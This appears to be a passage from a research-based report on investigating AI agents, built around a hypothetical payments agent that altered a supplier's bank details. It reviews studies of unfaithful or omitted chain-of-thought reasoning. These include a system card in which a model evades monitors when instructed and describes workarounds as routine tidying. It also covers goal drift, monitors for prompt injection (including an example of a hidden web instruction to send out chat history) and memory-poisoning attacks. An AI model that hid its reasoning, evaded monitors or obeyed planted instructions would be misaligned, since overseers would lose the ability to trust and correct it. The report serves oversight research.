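| 3.m | The model needs at least *m* forward passes in a row mainly for the attribute | The model has to work out at some length what the patient's age implies |

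Each level in the table is stricter than the one above it. The experiments with hints were at level 0. Bürger and colleagues count a case as level 1 if the model gives the target answer with a probability below 1% when forced to answer immediately.

The researchers' main medical test used records of thyroid patients. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to choose among ten conditions from 22 attributes such as age, medication and hormone levels, and the target was the correct diagnosis. For each attribute, the researchers removed one sentence from the patient's description and compared the results, using up to 2,000 runs for each version. Models often copy out all the patient's details before they start reasoning, so an attribute counted as mentioned only if the model used it in its argument.

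The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed written reasoning, and an attribute labeled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone that doctors also prescribe) influenced at least 24%. But the model almost never used either attribute in its reasoning, and both scored close to zero. Bürger and colleagues also saw clear failures for sex and age in a second medical test with 48 possible diseases. They report failures in other models too, the largest with 31 billion parameters.

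Because the model couldn't have reached these diagnoses without reasoning, rationalisation can't explain the omissions. But the patient's sex could still have changed the answer at the end, after the model had done most of the reasoning in writing. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute and found the earliest point where its preferred answer stopped changing. They then added the attribute to the prompt, held the reasoning fixed, and asked for an answer. If the attribute acted separately from the reasoning, it should have had nearly its full effect here, but sex had only about 7% of its total effect and the thyroxine query about 14%. Most of the influence therefore ran through the written reasoning, which puts these failures at level 2. The patient's sex changed the steps the model wrote, but the model hardly ever gave it as a reason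 for them.

A narrower version of the reply may still hold. Bürger and colleagues suspect that omissions will stop at level 3.m if *m* is large enough, because a model that has to think about something at length will usually have to write about it. They put the earlier successes of Emmons and others at that level. They also name exceptions, such as training that rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless.

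These experiments show that a model can leave out an influence even when there is no apparent reason to hide it. An experienced doctor's judgement might also shift with a patient's sex without the doctor mentioning it, and most people wouldn't call that concealment. The experiments don't establish how often a leading model would omit something dangerous, because the tasks are all benign and the models are small by the standards of 2026.

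Supplier 417 is probably a level 0 case. Copying an account number from a document into a tool call takes hardly any reasoning, so the agent could have acted on the note, the hidden line or the other firm's notice without writing anything about where the number came from. The investigator therefore can't rely much on the argument that hard tasks show up in an agent's written reasoning.

### A thousand runs and one payment

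An investigator also can't tell which individual changes of account the false note influenced, and a better model or a better score wouldn't fix this. The experiment with the note produced 600 changes, of which the note influenced at least 240, but the results don't show which ones. Bürger and colleagues therefore make claims only about sets of responses, not about any single one.

If Friday's payment resembles the runs in the experiment, the chance that the note influenced it is between 40% and 100%. More runs would make the 0.60 and the 0.36 more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they can attribute at least 40% of the cases in a group to a hazard but can't tell whether it caused a particular patient's illness.

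The range can be narrow if the effect is large. If the agent changed the account in 95% of runs with a passage present and 3% without it, R would be 0.92/0.95, or about 0.97. An investigator could then be fairly confident about Friday too, if the repeated runs matched Friday's conditions. But a low R doesn't rule out the note as a cause, because R would be zero if the hidden line was enough to cause the change every time without the note.

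What the agent wrote on Friday doesn't settle the matter. If it cited the note, that is some evidence that the note influenced it, but to quantify that evidence the investigator would need to know how often the agent cites a document that had no influence on it, and the experiment doesn't provide that rate. If the agent didn't cite the note, the thyroid results are a reason not to conclude that the note had no effect. Bürger and colleagues suggest that methods for reading a model's internal activations might one day identify influences in individual cases.

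### GPT-6 Astra

Most of the evidence so far comes from small or older models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, says that Astra is less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which each monitor had one of three views of the same runs. One monitor saw only the inputs and reasoning, another saw only the inputs, actions and outputs, and a third saw everything. The tests covered all three kinds of question (influence, process and outcome), and the score combined how often a monitor caught what it should with how often it correctly found nothing.

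Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse too. Most of the drop in the reasoning-only scores is because Astra's reasoning is shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. On several tasks, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning.

The gap remained in one test, where OpenAI added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in Astra's reasoning looked independent of it. Bürger and colleagues found the same kind of omission in small models. But Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the outputs did better on Astra. An investigator should therefore read an agent's messages to the user as closely as its reasoning.

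On some coding tasks that couldn't be done honestly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra more often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary tidying of code. Astra's wording makes monitoring harder, though OpenAI doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

OpenAI also tested Astra with written reasoning switched off and found that it could do far more than earlier models could without it. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks a model can complete without written reasoning, measured by how long they take a person, may have become about ten times longer. This weakens the argument that hard tasks produce written reasoning that people can read, because what counts as hard depends on the model. A task that needed a page of reasoning in 2025 might need none from Astra. Customers can't switch Astra's reasoning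 off, and OpenAI had no plans to let them, but Astra can still write very little when reasoning is on.

A model may also write innocuous reasoning while doing something its overseers would object to. Astra did this better than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI instructed it to try. OpenAI stresses that its findings about evading monitors come largely from such instructions, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The caveat about instructions doesn't apply to the shorter reasoning or the patient's missing opinion, which appeared in tests where nobody had asked Astra to hide anything.

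OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text. If it can't, monitoring should still work for misbehaviour that requires a lot of reasoning. But OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident in its current monitoring.

### Diffusion and looped models

Some newer designs let a model do more computation between readable pieces of text. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and a large set of internal numbers that people can't read directly.

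Engels and colleagues measured the longest chain of computation DiffusionGemma can carry out without passing through something readable. That chain is 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4, the ordinary model it derives from, if the intermediate numbers are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as long if they are readable. To find out which figure applies, the researchers cut the numbers down to the few most likely tokens at each position. DiffusionGemma did just as well on their tests with only eight tokens per position, and the most likely tokens were mostly guesses at the final wording.

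DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 performed about equally in monitoring tests. But the order of DiffusionGemma's text is less informative, because the model can change an early sentence to fit a later one. If such a model ran the payments agent, it could settle on the change first and then add "the account number is out of date" at the top of its reasoning. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on details of how DiffusionGemma works and may not hold for later models.

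A looped model runs each token through the same layers several times before moving on to the next, so it can compute more without writing more. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested Ouro, a family of small models with an adjustable number of loops. They gave the models a cue, such as a user's guess at the answer, and measured how often the models acknowledged using it. Their score builds on the same excess fraction that Bürger and colleagues use.

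When the models were told to hide the cue, extra loops lowered the score on three of eight tasks. For the smaller model, going from four loops to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. The score stayed fairly steady on the other five tasks. Each question had only four runs per condition, so the averages are more reliable than the estimate for any one question, which is very rough.

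Wang and colleagues also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under normal instructions, it scored 81% on average, against 67% to 77% for the others. The models differ in many other ways, including their training, so this doesn't show that looping improves monitorability, but it is evidence that looping by itself doesn't ruin it.

This would matter for Astra if it is looped, as Fortune (2026) reported, though Wang and colleagues treat that as speculation. OpenAI found that Astra is much better than its predecessors at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, and OpenAI is quite confident that architecture changes did not cause this. That confidence applies only to Astra's control over its reasoning, which is one part of the decline.

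The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

### Who receives the reasoning

How much of an agent's written reasoning an investigator can read depends on the model and who runs it. Companies that use Claude or Codex can read a summary at most, while a company that runs an open model itself can read the full text.

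A summary of the reasoning can also leave out information. The payments agent might have written that it was relying on a saved note, and the summarising model might have shortened this to "updated the supplier's bank details to match current information". Someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the agent or the summarising model left out the note.

Outside testers sometimes see more of a model's reasoning, on terms that vary by model. OpenAI gave METR the original reasoning of GPT-5 for the SHUSHCAST tests, but asked METR to use only OpenAI's own models as monitors to read those transcripts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when measuring how often the models wrote that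 they might be in a test.

OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, and its monitoring covers the reasoning as well as the actions. If Astra ran the payments agent, OpenAI's monitor would therefore have had access to text that the accounts department couldn't read. But the monitor checks for misaligned behaviour by the model, and an agent that updates a supplier's record because of a note in its memory might appear to be doing its job.

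## Can an agent's goal, and a change in it, be inferred from its behaviour?

An investigator who can't rely on an agent's written reasoning might look only at what the agent did. People judge each other this way all the time. Someone who sees a woman run towards a bus stop, slow down as the bus pulls away and check the timetable will conclude that she wanted that bus. Bayesian inverse planning is a formal version of this inference. It reverses the process of planning actions to reach a goal by inferring the goal from the actions.

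### From actions to goals

The method starts with a list of goals the agent might have. For each goal *g*, the investigator estimates how plausible it was beforehand, and how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the observed action *a*. Bayes' rule combines the two estimates (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(*g* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *g*) × P(*g*)

With only two possible goals, odds are easier to use. The investigator multiplies the prior odds of the first goal against the second by how many times more likely the action is under the first than under the second.

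Suppose the payments agent serves either its employer or an outsider who wants the company's money, and the odds that it serves the outsider start at 1 to 99. (All figures in this example are invented.) The agent routinely pays invoices to the accounts on file. An agent serving the outsider would do that too, because missed payments would soon expose it. These payments are therefore equally likely under either goal, and the odds are still 1 to 99 after five hundred of them. A long clean record is evidence only against the possibility that the agent serves the outsider and would have stolen money by now.

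Then the agent changes supplier 417's bank details without being asked. If an agent serving the outsider would do this on 40 Fridays in 100, and an agent serving the employer on 1 in 100, the change is 40 times likelier under the outsider's goal:

1/99 × 40 = 40/99

Odds of 40 to 99 are a probability of 40/139, or about 29%. One unusual action has raised the probability from 1% to 29%, but the agent is still more likely to be serving its employer.

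A similar change to another supplier's record would raise the odds to 1,600 to 99, a probability of 94%, if the two changes were independent. But they may well not be, because an agent that confuses similar company names will probably do so more than once. A second mistake would therefore be much less surprising than the first.

All of this depends on the figure of 40. To estimate it, the investigator has to know how an agent with a given goal would pursue it, and observing behaviour alone isn't enough to establish that.

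### Opposite goals with identical payments

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) worked out how serious this problem is. They wrote about inferring what people want, but their argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy (what the agent does in each situation). An observer can't see *R* or *p*, and can at best learn the policy *p*(*R*).

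Many pairs of reward and planner produce the same policy. Here are four that fit every payment the agent has ever made:

| What the agent scores highly | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Money reaching the right suppliers | Always picks the action with the highest score |
| Money failing to reach the right suppliers | Always picks the action with the lowest score |
| Nothing, since every action scores zero | Follows a fixed habit |
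| Whatever it in fact does | Always picks the action with the highest score |

The agent in the second row has the opposite goal to the agent in the first, and always chooses the worst action for achieving it. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so the two agents do the same thing in every situation.

Most people would reply that the first row is the simplest explanation and that the others are silly. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second row needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first. The last two rows are close to the simplest pairs possible. A believable account of a real person is probably longer, because it has to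 specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it.)

More observation doesn't solve the problem either, because the ambiguity in the table remains even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. Ng and Russell recognised in 2000, in one of the first papers on inferring rewards from behaviour, that several rewards can fit the same actions. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every score changes no decision, and some disappears if the observer watches a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments.

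All four rows predict the same payments, so someone who knew that much might not care which was true. But an investigator has seen only some Fridays and wants to infer a goal to predict the others. The goal also matters to anyone who builds a second system to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, whatever such a system does, its losses would be at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

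### The assumptions that make inference possible

Researchers usually get around this by assuming something about the planner. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the most common assumption is noisy rationality, which means that an agent makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often than worse ones. For a single choice, the probability of action *a* is

P(*a* | *R*) ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*a*))

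where *Q*(*a*) is the action's value under the reward *R* and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. Requiring β to be positive rules out the perfectly bad agent. If someone reversed the sign of both the reward and β, every probability would stay the same, so the observations could never have ruled that agent out.

Noisy rationality works badly when an agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. If the payments agent keeps confusing two firms with nearly identical names, an investigator using this model will tend to infer that the agent wants to pay the wrong firm. The investigator can fix that by adding "sometimes confuses similar names" to the model of the planner, but has to think of that mistake first.

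People infer each other's goals every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. With a software agent, an investigator can start from the standing instructions and the clerk's request, which describe a goal. Developers train models to follow such text, so it is reasonable to assume that the agent is making a fairly competent attempt at that goal, but this assumption fails if someone has manipulated the agent.

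Another way to identify an agent's goal is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She stays in the hand, which could be because she wants his money and her cards look stronger, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and his confidence suggests he'll win. Her move doesn't show which, but if Alice were a short program, a reader could see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the program's labels meant what they seemed to.

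An agent's goal can be inferred very accurately when there are few possible goals and a lot of behaviour to learn from. In *Which Truths to Tell*, Starace (2026) had language-model agents play a text-based dungeon game. Each agent had one of four motivations, such as gathering wealth or avoiding risk, and one of nine moral outlooks from *Dungeons & Dragons*. Classifiers trained on behaviour from 17,411 games identified the motivation with 98% to 100% accuracy. They identified the moral outlook only 49% of the time, and agents with good outlooks were especially hard to tell apart.

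In that game, a wealth-seeking agent behaves differently from a cautious one nearly all the time. But an agent stealing from its employer would have a reason to act normally, and nobody would have thousands of labelled examples of such theft.

### Measuring drift in a simulated investment fund

Detecting a change in an agent's goal may be easier than identifying the goal, because an investigator can compare the agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Goal drift, a departure over time from the goal an agent was given, can happen without an attacker.

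Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced a test that later researchers have reused. The agent manages investments for an invented firm called Apex Capital. Its standing instructions give it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each simulated quarter, the agent gets new prices and can buy and sell shares. The researchers sorted the shares into those that suit the assigned goal and those that suit a competing goal, such as maximising profit.

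In some runs, the agent receives news and emails that push it towards the competing goal, but it is never told to change goals. In others, it is instructed to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size and then return to cutting emissions, and it has to recognise for itself when to switch back.

The researchers compare each of these runs with a baseline run that has no pressure and no temporary goal. They give one score for acting wrongly. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into suitable shares in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is

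0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

Another score measures how far the agent fails to sell shares that it should no longer own after a temporary goal ends. It is the fraction of the portfolio still in the old group at the end, minus the same fraction for the baseline run. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and negative results count as 0.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. With plainly worded instructions and under pressure alone, the models scored 0.51 to 0.93 for acting wrongly when their assigned goal was profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. More forceful instructions reduced the drift in every case.

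The temporary goal was harder to handle, even with the forceful instructions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for acting wrongly in 240 runs, some of which began with 64 steps of profit-seeking, but it occasionally failed to sell old shares.

The models consistently drifted more by failing to make corrections than by taking wrong actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, almost always bought the right shares after a temporary goal ended but increasingly kept the wrong ones. This kind of drift is hard to detect from logs, because a log records the actions an agent takes. If the payments agent saved a wrong account number and didn't fix it after receiving the right one, the log would have no entry for that failure.

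### Drift inherited from another agent

Arike and colleagues also investigated why agents drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of these replies. They suspect that agents tend to continue whatever pattern is already in the context window, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

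This suggests that one agent could pick up drift from another. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in March 2026 with newer models in the same simulated fund. They used a different score, which depends on what the agent owns at a given moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable holdings − unsuitable holdings) / total budget

An agent with 70% of its budget in suitable shares and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.3. The score returns to zero if the agent moves its whole budget into suitable shares, which makes recovery easier to see. The score is less informative about an agent that does nothing, since an agent holding only cash would score 0.5 without having bought any unsuitable shares.

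Under the usual pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift from its assigned goal, profit, over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then took a 30-step transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, gave it to each of the other models as history, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure in their own runs, adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

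In a harder version, which used a transcript with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero. Most of the other models put new money into the right shares but kept the old ones, again failing to correct their holdings.

The takeover test under pressure used a single drifting transcript, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact ranking probably matters little now. The effect was also weaker in another setting, a simulated emergency room where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. (In that test, an agent that drifted was one that put the sickest patients first. A drift score measures departure from the assigned goal, whether or not the goal was any good.)

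Inherited drift would be a fifth possible history for the payments agent. Suppose a cheaper model handled the invoices until last month and got into the habit of updating account numbers from whatever document it had read last. If the harness kept the record of that work in the context window when the company switched models, the new model might continue the habit without any attacker or false note being involved.

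Menon and colleagues also found a case in which the score was misleading. With less explicit instructions, GPT-5 mini did not follow the profit goal perfectly after taking over. When the instructions stated clearly that it had to use its entire budget, including shares it already owned, it followed the goal consistently. The unclear instructions may have caused the earlier failure, though Menon and colleagues also consider that the model interpreted them in a way that suited an existing preference. An observer who saw only the trades couldn't have told whether the model's goal had changed or its instructions were unclear.

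### A lost goal and a misdirected one

An agent can also forget its goal, which then drops out of its later work, or remember the goal but attach it to the wrong object. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, August 2026) proposes measuring the first error, commitment drift, separately from the second, binding drift. The mix-up between supplier 417 and the firm with a similar name would be binding drift, because the agent was still trying to update the right supplier's record and pay the invoice.

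The two failures need different fixes. A stored copy of the plan might help an agent that loses its goal, but it wouldn't help one that looks up the wrong supplier.

Arjmandi tested the idea on an agent that plays puzzle games, in which ordinary code stores the plan and checks the model's claims. At each step, software compares the agent's action with the plan. It counts a planned action aimed at the wrong object as a binding error, and an action unrelated to the plan as abandonment. When Arjmandi removed the stored plan, the abandonment rate rose from 0.00 to 1.00, while the binding error rate stayed at 0.00.

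That result is less impressive than it looks. In the runs without a stored plan, software still worked out a plan but didn't show it to the agent, which unsurprisingly failed to follow it. The figure of 1.00 also comes from only two usable runs of one game. Arjmandi couldn't produce binding drift because the code that handled aiming prevented it. The agent completed no levels in 52 runs.

The distinction still seems useful for an investigation. Arjmandi also reports that an early version of the software attributed some clicks to the wrong object and recorded drift that hadn't happened. An investigator who mixed up the two suppliers while reading the payment log could make a similar error.

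### Monitors that compare actions with the task

A company needs to notice drift while its agent is working, without a baseline run or a neat division of actions into two groups. Several monitors try to do this by asking a language model whether the agent's actions fit its task.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, part of a set of open-source security tools that Meta uses. AlignmentCheck uses a larger model to read the agent's reasoning and actions and look for signs that the agent has moved away from what the user asked. In one example, an agent planning a beach holiday reads a web page with a hidden instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an attacker. The user's request doesn't call for that, so AlignmentCheck should stop the agent before it sends anything.

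*The Task Shield* (2024) describes a similar monitor that checks whether each instruction the agent encounters, and each tool call it makes, contributes to the user's goals. The monitor can therefore reject an instruction in a web page even if it doesn't look malicious. It uses a language model to make these judgements, so it may do worse with a weaker model, and an attacker who knows about it may be able to word an instruction so that it seems to help the user.

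Both monitors judge the agent's actions against the current request. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) instead use the purpose for which a company deployed the agent. Their system, built at Microsoft, draws up an "intent profile" from the company's policies and the agent's role and configuration. The profile sets out the agent's mission, the tasks it may do, how it may use each tool, which data it may touch and what it must never do. They count even one action that breaks the profile as intent drift, but not a hidden instruction that the agent ignores.

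Copty and colleagues compared the monitors on more than 10,000 runs of AgentDojo, a simulated test of prompt injection with four agents, one of which does banking. AgentDojo's own software checked whether each attack had succeeded, and 2,480 had. Every monitor used GPT-4o and gave each run a score for how suspicious it looked:

| What the monitor used | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
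| The record of the run only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| The record and the agent's configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| AlignmentCheck, with the user's request as its standard | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| The record and the intent profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen run without one. With the alarm threshold set at a score of 0.5, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of successful attacks that set off an alarm.

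The intent profile has the best AUROC, but an investigator interpreting a single alarm would care more about precision. The figures imply that, in roughly 8,000 runs without a successful attack, AlignmentCheck raised about 97 false alarms and the profile-based monitor about 735. An AlignmentCheck alarm was therefore about 76 times as likely in a run with a successful attack as in one without, compared with about 10 times for the profile-based monitor. If 1% of runs had a successful attack, the probability of one after an alarm would be about 43% with AlignmentCheck and 9% with the profile-based monitor.

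The comparison at a threshold of 0.5 is a little unfair, because the monitors' scores aren't on a common scale and a higher threshold would reduce the profile's false alarms. A bigger weakness is that only 97 of the runs contained no attack. Nearly all the other runs without a successful attack contained a failed attack, so the test is little help in estimating how often either monitor would interrupt an agent doing ordinary work.

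The profile helped most in a different test, which used 887 invented interactions involving 35 agents. Some of the requests were harmless but outside the agent's job. A model that read the company's policies and the agent's configuration directly scored only 8% at spotting these requests, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that used the profile scored 76%.

Neither standard would do much to distinguish the four original histories of supplier 417. A monitor that relies on the request might pass all four, as might the model that reviews AgentSight's records, because paying an invoice can involve updating an account number. If a profile required a clerk to confirm any change of bank details, the monitor should flag all four, but this requirement is another form of the phone-call rule.

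A monitor of this kind can show that an action was out of bounds, but not whether the cause was a new goal, false information or a mix-up of names. Other methods check the model's activations for signs of drift, or rerun the agent with the user's request hidden.

### When a change of plan looks like drift

A good agent often departs from its first plan. It breaks a large task into smaller ones and changes them as it learns more. If the payments agent finds that an invoice is a duplicate, it should not pay it and should perhaps write to the supplier. A monitor that compared each action with the original request might wrongly flag the letter.

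Goal drift can be hard to detect from an agent's behaviour. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal, often through actions that look reasonable one at a time. In one example, an agent finds the name of an actress, which it needs to answer a question, then runs three more searches on the same film. In another, a checking agent keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough. Each agent is doing its immediate job, so an observer could see the problem only by knowing what the whole task required.

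Shen and colleagues built a supervising agent that watches another agent and intervenes when it goes off course. Without special training, the supervisor improved results on seven question-answering tests by only 1.84 points on average, and it worsened the results of a team of several agents. They then trained the supervisor by pausing runs partway through, trying several interventions, and comparing the final results with the result without intervention. The average improvement rose to 6.66 points, with about one intervention per task, and the team's results improved by 5.34 points.

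This training doesn't require a definition of drift, because the supervisor learns where stepping in changes the result. But it needs tasks whose results can be scored soon afterwards, such as quiz questions with known answers. Payments are harder to score quickly, because one sent to the wrong account may look successful until the supplier complains.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers still have no general criterion for goal drift. It contrasts an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence, which is acceptable, with one that pursues a mistaken interpretation of its orders. An observer can't tell the two apart from a list of actions alone, because the list doesn't show what information the agent had or what its commander meant.

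The calculation about supplier 417 has the same gap, because it included the agent's goal but not its beliefs. Suppose the 1% chance that an agent serving its employer would change the account comes entirely from the 2 Fridays in 100 when its context window contains a message announcing a new account, which it acts on half the time. On the other 98 Fridays, it never changes the record.

Now the investigator finds the false note in the window. An agent serving its employer would change the account half the time when such a note is present. Suppose an agent serving the outsider would also do so about half the time, and the note is equally likely to be there whichever goal the agent has. The change is then equally likely under both goals, instead of 40 times more likely under the outsider's, and the probability that the agent serves the outsider falls from 29% back to 1%. The investigator would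 then learn more by finding out how the note got into memory than by studying more payments.

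## How can the influence of memory on a later action be traced?

The agent had held the false note about supplier 417 in memory for three weeks when it changed the bank details. To show that the note caused the change, an investigator would have to trace it from the email to the memory store and then into Friday's context window. The investigator would also have to show that the agent would probably have acted differently without the note, which is by far the hardest step.

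### Where an agent keeps its memories

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates memory that serves a single task from memory that carries over to later tasks. Within a task, an agent's memory is mainly its context window, including any summary that has replaced older history. Across tasks, the agent might keep summaries of past conversations, notes and instruction files, or a searchable store.

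A conversation summary is a short text that a model writes about a finished session. An instruction file is ordinary text that the harness loads at the start of a session, such as AGENTS.md, where many coding agents look for a project's standing rules. A searchable store can hold thousands of entries, but only a few enter the context window at any one step. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) lists vector databases (which find entries similar in meaning to the request), key-value stores (which look up entries by an exact label) and structured databases. The note about supplier 417 was probably in a store like these, since the harness retrieved it when that supplier had an invoice due.

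A memory entry may change after the agent writes it. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a well-designed memory system summarises new material, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes entries. This is useful maintenance, but it destroys evidence. The note an investigator finds after the payment may be a rewritten version of the one the agent received on Friday.

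### Writing, retrieval and use

A company that wants to trace its agent's memory should log each write to memory, including the saved text, the session, the contents of the context window at the time, and the old version of any entry that changed. For each retrieval, it should log the exact text that the harness put into the window. A copy of the whole store can't replace the retrieval log because, as *From Storage to Experience* (2026) points out, the store and the part of it retrieved at one step are different things.

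The third event is use, in which a retrieved entry changes what the agent does. No log can record use directly, because whether an entry changed an action depends on what the agent would have done without it.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured the three events separately in five memory systems. They added a false instruction to one tool result in an agent's first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in later sessions. Each session started with a fresh context window, so the instruction could only reach it through memory. Their main test had 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. The same model also judged whether any recognisable version of the instruction was in memory:

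| Memory system | Instruction written to memory | Retrieved in later tasks | Carried out when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% | 90% | 23% |
| Graphiti (a graph of facts) | 98% | 33% | 23% |
| Letta (layers of memory) | 99% | 65% | 24% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% | 57% | 14% |
| Memora (facts linked to past sessions) | 98% | 86% | 24% |

In four of the systems, the agent carried out the instruction in only about a quarter of the tasks where it was retrieved, so retrieval alone doesn't prove influence. Storage doesn't guarantee retrieval either. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned a list of facts that left it out.

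Agents act on false memories much more often when the memory fits the task. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six models with false memories about a user's preferences or ways of working. Once such a memory was in the context window, the models did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of related agent tasks, but in 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. The memories worked best when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a step in a workflow.

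Relevance probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, because Yang and colleagues averaged over all later tasks, whether or not the false instruction had much to do with them. The wording of the instruction also matters. When Yang and colleagues let a language model refine it by trial and error, the rate of use in Letta rose from 24% to 64%.

The note about supplier 417 was highly relevant to Friday's task of paying the supplier's next invoice, because it contained instructions for handling that invoice. This makes it more likely that the agent used the note. But the hidden line in the invoice was also relevant, and these experiments don't show which of two relevant texts an agent would follow.

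### Catching a false memory

The easiest time to stop a false memory is before the agent saves it. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed models not to form memories from outside documents. One set of instructions, refined by an automatic search, cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 saved false memories about a user from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. Marking outside documents as untrusted, with a reminder not to form memories from them, kept Kimi-K2.6's rate at 5% or less under both attacks, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved false memories in at least 67% of attempts. The researchers also had a second model scan each document first and remove anything that looked like an attempt to plant a memory. The best scanner scored above 0.96 for locating such passages.

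An agent that rarely saves false memories may still act on them if they reach its context. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed its own memory, it saved false memories meant to influence its actions in only 6.5% of attempts. But when the researchers put such memories directly into its context window, it acted on them in 60% of related tasks.

A scanner looks for an attempt in progress, but an investigator may have only the resulting entry. A false entry such as "Supplier 417 has confirmed a new account" looks exactly like a true one, so the investigator would need to phone the supplier to check it.

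An attack on an agent's memory may leave no false entry to find. *MemForm* (2026) describes attacks on the process that forms memories. These can change which experiences the system keeps, the order in which it merges them, or the circumstances it attaches to an otherwise valid experience. Suppose the payments agent had ten notes about changes of bank details, nine of which mentioned a phone call to the supplier, and an attacker got the system to keep only the tenth. That note would be accurate, but the agent might conclude from it that no phone call was needed. The defences that *MemForm* tested gave only partial protection, which varied with the point of attack.

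### Effects that arrive sessions later

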